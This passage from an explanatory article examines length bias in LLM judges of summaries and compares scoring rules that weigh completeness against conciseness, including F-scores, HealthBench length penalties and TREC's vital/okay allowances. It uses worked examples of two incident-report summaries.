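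Some of that difference could arise without any bias. If the longer response is better in most pairs and people sometimes choose wrongly, a larger share of the choices for shorter responses will be mistakes, so even an excellent judge will disagree with those choices more often. People in this dataset did tend to favour longer responses, so the scores may overstate the bias. Both models are also very old now.

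### Repetition, filler and missing content

Another approach is to change a text's length in a known way and see how the judge responds. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, using DiverseSumm, a collection of 245 news stories, each covered by ten articles. A summary's coverage depends on how many of the articles' different answers it includes. To test for length bias, they doubled each summary's length by repeating it in full. The repetition adds no information, so a fair judge should give both versions the same coverage score.

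When GPT-4 rated one summary at a time for coverage, it scored the original higher in 53% of cases and the repeated version higher in 16%. When it compared the two side by side, it almost never preferred either, choosing the original 1.1% of the time and the repeated version 0.8%. GPT-4 may have lowered the coverage score because of the repetition, even though repeating content doesn't reduce coverage.

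Huang and colleagues also compared GPT-4's coverage scores with human ones. The rank correlation was 0.37 when GPT-4 rated one summary at a time and 0.32 when it compared summaries side by side in both orders. Rating one at a time therefore matched human judgments at least as well, even though repetition affected its results more.

Their test shows that a judge can dislike redundancy, but the same judge may well credit exhaustive detail as coverage.

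*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five newer judges, again on general responses rather than summaries. It compared responses with versions that were either padded with filler or missing part of their content. When the longer response was more complete, the judges preferred it 88% to 100% of the time. Across the tests, most of the judges favoured longer text, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise text. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler but rewarded completeness.

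A judge can therefore detect padding and still give credit for content, but we can't infer from this how it would treat the frozen peas in Summary B.

Leading models can also rate a shorter summary higher when its content is better. All five judges in the comparison by Liu and colleagues rated the human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, although the models' summaries were longer. A strong preference for length should have produced the opposite result. The results exclude each judge's scores for its own summaries.

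The judges' conciseness scores were less useful for spotting long summaries, since several models scored as high as the human writers or slightly higher. But the human raters hadn't seen a clear difference either.

### Agreement with people on coverage

A judge that can't tell how much a summary covers is of little use, even if it has no length bias. *LLM-ReSum* had three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters rate summaries from 1 to 5, and combined their scores in three ways. The table shows rank correlations between the coverage scores and human ratings.

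| Judge | News | Science papers | Government reports | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.06 | 0.34 |
| Linkbricks 32B | 0.85 | 0.15 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.65 | 0.26 | −0.31 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Majority vote | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Fourth model reviewing the three | 0.70 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 0.34 |

On government reports, neither the single judges nor the combinations showed any useful agreement with people. *LLM-ReSum* attributes this to the length of the reports, which it gives as about 27,600 words on average. That figure is probably a count of characters, because the same table gives the Reddit summaries an average of 227 words, and the OpenAI experiment that seems to have produced them limited them to 48 tokens. If the figure is in characters, the reports averaged only about 4,500 words, and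 length is a less convincing explanation.

The result for government reports is also imprecise. It appears to compare average scores for only 12 summarisation systems, so a moderate true correlation could appear near zero by chance. The human raters made yes-or-no judgements about sentences instead of rating whole summaries, so their scores may measure something slightly different. Also, the judges were small models, and a leading model might do much better.

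An older program, SummaC-CV, reached a correlation of 0.58 on the same reports. It checks whether the source supports a summary's claims, which isn't a measure of coverage. It was the best of about 20 automatic scores, so that result may be partly due to luck.

The human scores for news were SummEval's relevance ratings, for which annotators were told to penalise excess. The automatic judges were told to rate only how well a summary covered the important information, yet their scores closely reproduced the human ranking of systems. Surplus detail therefore probably had little effect on how people ranked those systems. The systems were old and their summaries were short, so there may have been little surplus to penalise.

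*LLM-ReSum* also uses a judge's scores to improve summaries. If a summary scores below 4 for clarity, accuracy, coverage or overall quality, the model receives the judge's comments and rewrites it, up to three times. Human raters preferred the revised version for coverage in 97% of comparisons, but for clarity in only 46%. The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to stay concise, but the judge doesn't score conciseness, so a summary can pass no matter how much unnecessary material it contains.

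### Agreement with people on relevance

Li and colleagues tested whether judges could identify summaries with poor relevance. They gave the judges SummEval's definition of relevance and used ratings by three developers of summarisation systems as the standard, counting 1 to 3 out of 5 as poor. They also used ratings by SummEval's crowdworkers for comparison.

The automatic judges matched the developers better than the crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers scored 0.51, GPT-4 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 0.71 on a measure that combines precision and recall for good and poor summaries.

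The judges still made many mistakes. The developers rated 21% of summaries as poor on relevance. GPT-4 caught 69% of these, but the developers had rated only 44% of the summaries it flagged as poor. Out of 100 summaries, it would flag about 33, about 18 of them wrongly, and miss six or seven of the 21 poor ones. The crowdworkers did far worse. They caught 17% of the poor summaries, and only 24% of the summaries they flagged were poor, barely better than the 21% expected from flagging at random.

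The judges also erred in different directions. Claude Sonnet gave little weight to redundant information, and GPT-4 gave low scores for missing details, both of which would favour an exhaustive summary. LLaMA 3 70B gave longer summaries low scores, which would count against one. A model developer could therefore get a different relevance result by switching judges, even with the same definition in the prompt. All of these judges are now old, and newer ones may follow the definition more closely.

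Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, looked for measurable features of a summary that predict its relevance rating. They also used SummEval, with ratings from people and several GPT models. The best predictor of both human and GPT ratings was how easily a small language model could predict the summary's words given the source. Other good predictors included the summary's similarity to the source, the variety of its words, and the number of words and syllables.

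Several of these features partly measure length, since a longer summary has more words and syllables and usually a greater variety of words. A detail copied from the source is also easy to predict from the source, whether or not any reader needs it. None of the features directly measures whether a detail is important. These are only correlations, so they don't establish what a person or a model bases a rating on, but both may give some credit for detail that is true but unneeded.

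Relevance ratings from the three GPT models that Sadeghi and colleagues ran themselves correlated only weakly to moderately with human ratings (0.20 to 0.41). When the prompt listed the features that best predicted human ratings, the correlations rose by at most 0.02. The list included word count and syllable count, so a judge that followed it more closely might match human ratings better while giving more weight to length.

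## How scoring rules trade coverage against brevity

When one summary covers more and another is more concise, even accurate ratings of both qualities don't settle which is better. Someone has to decide how much conciseness an extra key fact is worth, and a scoring rule turns that decision into a formula. Of the two summaries of the ammonia leak, Summary A has a completeness of 0.75 and a conciseness of 1.0, while Summary B has 1.0 and 0.40, so which one ranks higher depends on the formula.

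### Averages and F-scores

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

score = *w* × completeness + (1 − *w*) × conciseness,

where *w* is the weight on completeness, between 0 and 1. With equal weights, A wins by 0.875 to 0.70. B has 0.25 more completeness than A but 0.60 less conciseness, so B wins only if completeness counts more than 2.4 times as much as conciseness. That happens when *w* is above about 71%.

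Each weighting suits a different kind of reader. Equal weights suit someone who would give up one of the eight key facts if the share of useful sentences rose by an eighth, as a manager who can open the full report might. A weight above 71% on coverage suits someone who has only the summary and would rather read twelve useless sentences than miss the silent alarm and the closure.

The weighted average also trades completeness against conciseness at the same rate however long the summary gets. Suppose the full report has 200 sentences, eight of which carry the key facts. If the whole report were submitted as its own summary, it would score 1.0 for completeness and 0.04 for conciseness. With *w* at 80%, its overall score would be 0.81, compared with 0.80 for Summary A. A rule meant to protect a cautious reader would then rank the unsummarised report above a fairly good summary.

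The F-score avoids this because it is a weighted harmonic mean, like the reward that Ryu and colleagues used:

F = (1 + β²) × completeness × conciseness / (β² × conciseness + completeness).

A higher β favours completeness. The table shows how the ranking changes.

| β | Summary A | Summary B | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
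| 5 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

B overtakes A at a β of about 2.1. A β of 2 puts 80% of the weight on completeness, four times the weight on conciseness, so the common description of β as how many times more important completeness is understates its effect. C. J. van Rijsbergen, the computer scientist who devised the measure behind the F-score in the 1970s, defined β more exactly as the ratio of completeness to conciseness at which the reader would value a small gain in either equally. For example, a reader with a β of 2 who has a summary with a completeness of 0.8 and a conciseness of 0.4 wouldn't mind which of the two improved slightly. Few readers could say whether that fits them, so in practice β tends to be set by convention.

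### A price for length

Another option is to score only the content and then subtract a penalty for length. OpenAI does this in HealthBench Professional, a benchmark it released in 2026 to test models on the kinds of requests clinicians make to chatbots. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, count 236 consultations, 147 research questions and 142 writing tasks among the benchmark's 525 cases, so its scores do not measure summaries alone.

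The raw score is the share of rubric points earned, and the adjusted score is

adjusted score = raw score − 0.0000294 × (characters − 2,000).

The length adjustment subtracts 1.47 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 500 characters above 2,000. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. An answer of 4,400 characters loses about 7 points, which lowers a raw score of 60 to about 53.

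OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, explains that a longer answer may be better because it adds valuable information, but that it also has more chances to meet positive criteria. It also notes that needless length makes answers less useful to clinicians and other users, and that a developer could raise its model's score with longer answers that are no better in real use.

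There is good evidence that asking for longer answers raises rubric scores. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical cases in Chinese. The median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores rose with length. Each model answered the same cases each time, so differences in skill between models can't explain the rise. The rubric doesn't measure whether a doctor would have wanted the longer answers.

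OpenAI set the penalty by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and deriving an adjustment that is linear in length. The rate therefore seems to estimate how many points extra length typically earns, rather than how much it burdens the reader. The rates for OpenAI's other health benchmarks support this interpretation. Per 500 characters, the penalty is 2.99 points on the original HealthBench, 3.92 on a harder subset, and only 0.20 on a version limited to criteria that physicians agreed on, where models already score around 95. The highest rate is nearly 20 times the lowest, although a doctor takes about as long to read 500 characters in any of these benchmarks.

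### How much the adjustment changes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and earlier GPT-5.6 card together give raw scores, adjusted scores and average lengths for nine models. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Professional: raw | Professional: adjusted | Professional: characters | Original: raw | Original: adjusted | Original: characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 3,616 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 2,904 |
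| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 4,863 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,222 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 48.1 | 3,308 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 2,275 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 3,818 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 2,313 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 60.5 | 3,228 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 1,764 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 64.7 | 3,185 | 56.9 | 58.3 | 1,760 |

On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment lowered the nine models' scores by 3.5 to 8.4 points but didn't change their order. On the original HealthBench, it moved GPT-5.1 from first place to last and GPT-6 Astra from sixth to first.

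The length penalty decided the ranking on the original HealthBench but did not change it on HealthBench Professional. The penalty is twice as steep on the original, where the raw scores lie within 9 points of one another, compared with 20 on HealthBench Professional. The models with the best raw scores on HealthBench Professional also wrote fairly short answers.

The rate used to adjust scores for length can matter as much as the decision to adjust them. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained six open models on medical questions, which made the models' answers longer. The largest, Apertus-70B, improved from 39.4 to 49.3 on the original HealthBench. With scores adjusted for length, it improved from 35.7 to 40.3, about half as much. Another trained model led MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, by 1.4 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 2.2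 afterward.

But Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used the rate of 1.47 points, which OpenAI's system cards apply only to HealthBench Professional. At the cards' rate for the original HealthBench, 2.99 points, the trained Apertus model would score about a point below the untrained one. Neither rate is clearly right here, because OpenAI calibrated both on its own models and a different LLM graded these answers.

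A separate comparison suggests that the steeper rate would be too harsh on Apertus. Three LLM judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 516 clinical cases, and the trained model had a win rate of 89.7% under a majority vote. One judge favoured the trained model about equally whether its answer was much longer or only a little longer. The judges may still have liked something about longer answers in general, but it's hard to believe the training achieved nothing.

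### Cases that need a long answer

Cruz and Rey-Blanco object that shorter answers can be less appropriate. They built MDIA, a system in which several AI agents work together on a clinical question, and grouped its answers to HealthBench Professional by length. Answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, compared with 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. They report that the shortest answers tended to omit specific clinical facts in the rubric.

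These averages don't show that shortness caused the low scores. The short and long answers came from different cases, and a system may write little because it is stuck or because it refuses a request. About a third of the benchmark's cases are deliberate attempts to make a model go wrong.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco also ran a better test by shortening the answers. They told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters by cutting verbosity and "never content". Their instructions were to remove filler, preambles and headings over single sentences, but keep details such as doses, time limits and warning signs. The average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose from 0.617 to 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

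This 1.1-point gain may hide a loss of content. Cutting 1,594 characters adds 4.7 points under the length adjustment, so if both scores include the adjustment, as the paper implies, the raw score fell by about 3.6 points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, the paper's table of versions shows the score falling from 0.677 to 0.659, although a footnote gives the two numbers in the opposite order. Either change is small enough to be due to chance.

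A uniform length penalty causes the clearest problem when a case needs detail. Suppose a complete discharge summary for a patient who takes a dozen drugs needs 4,400 characters. A perfect summary of that length scores 93, while a 2,000-character version scores 95 even though it leaves out a changed dose worth 5 of the rubric's 100 points. A perfect 200-character answer to a simple question scores 105.

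Because the penalty is linear, the total points a model loses depend only on the average length of its answers. A model that writes 3,000 characters every time loses 2.9 points on average, as does one that writes 1,000 characters for the simpler half of the cases and 5,000 for the rest. The adjustment does not directly reward matching the length to the case, though the second model may get a better raw score.

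The same penalty can be too weak to discourage trivia. In the invented rubric for incident reports, a criterion of weight 2 out of 15 is worth 13 points, equal to the penalty for 4,500 characters at HealthBench Professional's rate. The sentence "Two fire engines arrived at 09:58" takes 34 characters. A model can therefore keep meeting easy criteria with almost no penalty, and loses points mainly for long passages that meet no criteria. Requiring important criteria to be met together, as some of the rubric experiments did, addresses this more directly.

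The length penalty hardly separates summaries A and B because both are so short. B loses 2 points for being about 660 characters longer, but it leads by 25 points on completeness. The penalty rate would have to be 13 times as high for A to score higher. Because the penalty was calibrated on long clinical answers, it is little help in deciding how much to include in a one-paragraph summary.

### Budgets and density

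An evaluator can avoid deciding how heavily to penalise length by giving every summary the same length limit and comparing only how well each one uses the space. The Document Understanding Conferences, a series of summarisation evaluations in the 2000s, set such limits, and in some years cut off any text that went over.

With a limit of 50 words, Summary A fits and keeps all six of its key facts, while Summary B is cut off partway through the sentence about the forklift driver, after stating one. With a limit of 200 words, both fit, and B scores higher for completeness. A word limit is a good model of a reader who will stop at a certain point, such as someone looking at a phone notification, but for anyone else it is a guess. Like the instruction to judge each book summary by its own length, it measures how well each summary uses its space but not how much space the reader would have liked.

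An evaluation that sets a strict length limit also can't show whether a model writes too much when no limit is given.

Dividing the score by the length seems like a way around both problems. In one of their charts, Zhao and colleagues show a density alongside the ordinary score:

density = score × 2,000 / characters.

If completeness is the score, Summary A has a density of 6.1 and Summary B has 2.2. But a summary that says only "The gas alarm did not sound." has a density of 8.9, with one key fact in 28 characters. Ranking by density would favour a summary that leaves out nearly everything, so density makes sense only as a supplement to the ordinary score, which is how Zhao and colleagues use it.

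### Vital and optional facts

All of these rules treat key facts as equally important unless the rubric gives them different weights. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, handled importance differently in 2003, when it tested question-answering systems on requests to explain who a person was or what a term meant. The systems weren't summarising a single document, but they had to make a similar choice about what to include.

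Assessors listed the facts that an answer might contain and marked each one as "vital" or "okay". Recall counted only the vital facts. Each fact from the list, vital or okay, also entitled the answer to 100 characters, not counting spaces. Precision was 1 if the answer stayed within its total allowance, and otherwise

precision = allowance / length.

TREC gave no credit for a fact rated "okay", but it let the answer be longer without penalty to make room for that fact. It combined recall and precision in an F-score with a β of 5, which it lowered to 3 the next year.

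Suppose the managers mark five of their eight facts as vital: the leak, the corroded valve, the missed inspection, the silent alarm and the replacement of the valves. Summary A has four of the five, for a recall of 0.80, and is well within its 600-character allowance. With a β of 3, it scores 0.82. Summary B has all five and earns an 800-character allowance. It uses about 740 characters, so it gets a perfect score even though it mentions the frozen peas. The allowance has room for twelve unneeded sentences if they are short.

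Halving the allowance to 50 characters per fact lowers B's score to 0.92, which is still higher than A's. Also reducing β to 1 puts A ahead, 0.89 to 0.70. Marking facts as vital changes which omissions lower the score, but evaluators must still decide how much to penalize length.

One advantage of the allowance over HealthBench Professional's penalty is that it grows with the number of listed facts an answer includes. A discharge summary that needs to list a dozen drugs would get the space to do so. The okay category is also useful when the reader could be one of several people. If the managers' facts are vital and the insurer's extra ones are okay, a summary neither gains nor loses by mentioning the peas.

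Someone still has to sort the facts into vital and okay, and relying on one assessor's sorting is crude because an answer with several okay facts and no vital ones scores zero. In 2006, Jimmy Lin and Dina Demner-Fushman proposed asking several assessors and weighting each fact by how many of them called it vital. This makes better use of disagreement, but it produces a list for an average reader, who may not resemble either the manager or the insurer.

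### One score or several

CREAM, a 2024 method for comparing AI summaries of meetings, assesses completeness and conciseness, and its developers say the right balance depends on the user. Someone who missed a meeting may want every decision and the reasons for it, while someone who attended may need only a list of what to do next. If so, no single weighting of completeness and conciseness is right for both readers, and a combined score published alone doesn't show which reader it favors.

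Summaries with different faults can also get the same combined score. With the weight on completeness at 12/17, Summaries A and B both score 0.82, although one leaves out the alarm and the other is mostly clutter. Real models can tie in the same way. On the original HealthBench, OpenAI reports an adjusted score of 49.6 for both GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant. The first had a raw score of 50.8 with answers averaging 2,208 characters, and the second had 47.9 with 1,724. A user who wants fuller answers has reason to prefer the first, and one who wants shorter answers has reason to prefer the second, but they couldn't tell the two models apart from the adjusted score alone.

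OpenAI's cards are a good example of how to avoid this. They print the raw score and average length next to the adjusted score, so readers can apply their own length penalty. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1's raw score is 7.3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but its answers are about 2,460 characters longer. GPT-5.1 therefore comes out ahead on this benchmark unless the reader's penalty is more than about 1.5 points per 500 characters, in which case Astra does.

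Average length doesn't measure conciseness. Evaluators can check each sentence of a summary against a list of key facts, so reporting completeness and conciseness separately is more informative. Naming the vital facts that a summary missed would also help, because completeness counts every omission equally.

Separate scores aren't always enough, because a buyer has to pick one model, a leaderboard has to rank models, and reinforcement learning generally requires a single reward. The weights have the widest effect in training, where they shape what the model writes for everyone who doesn't say what they want. If a developer sets the weight on completeness at 80% to suit readers who can't check the source, readers who have the source open will also get longer summaries.
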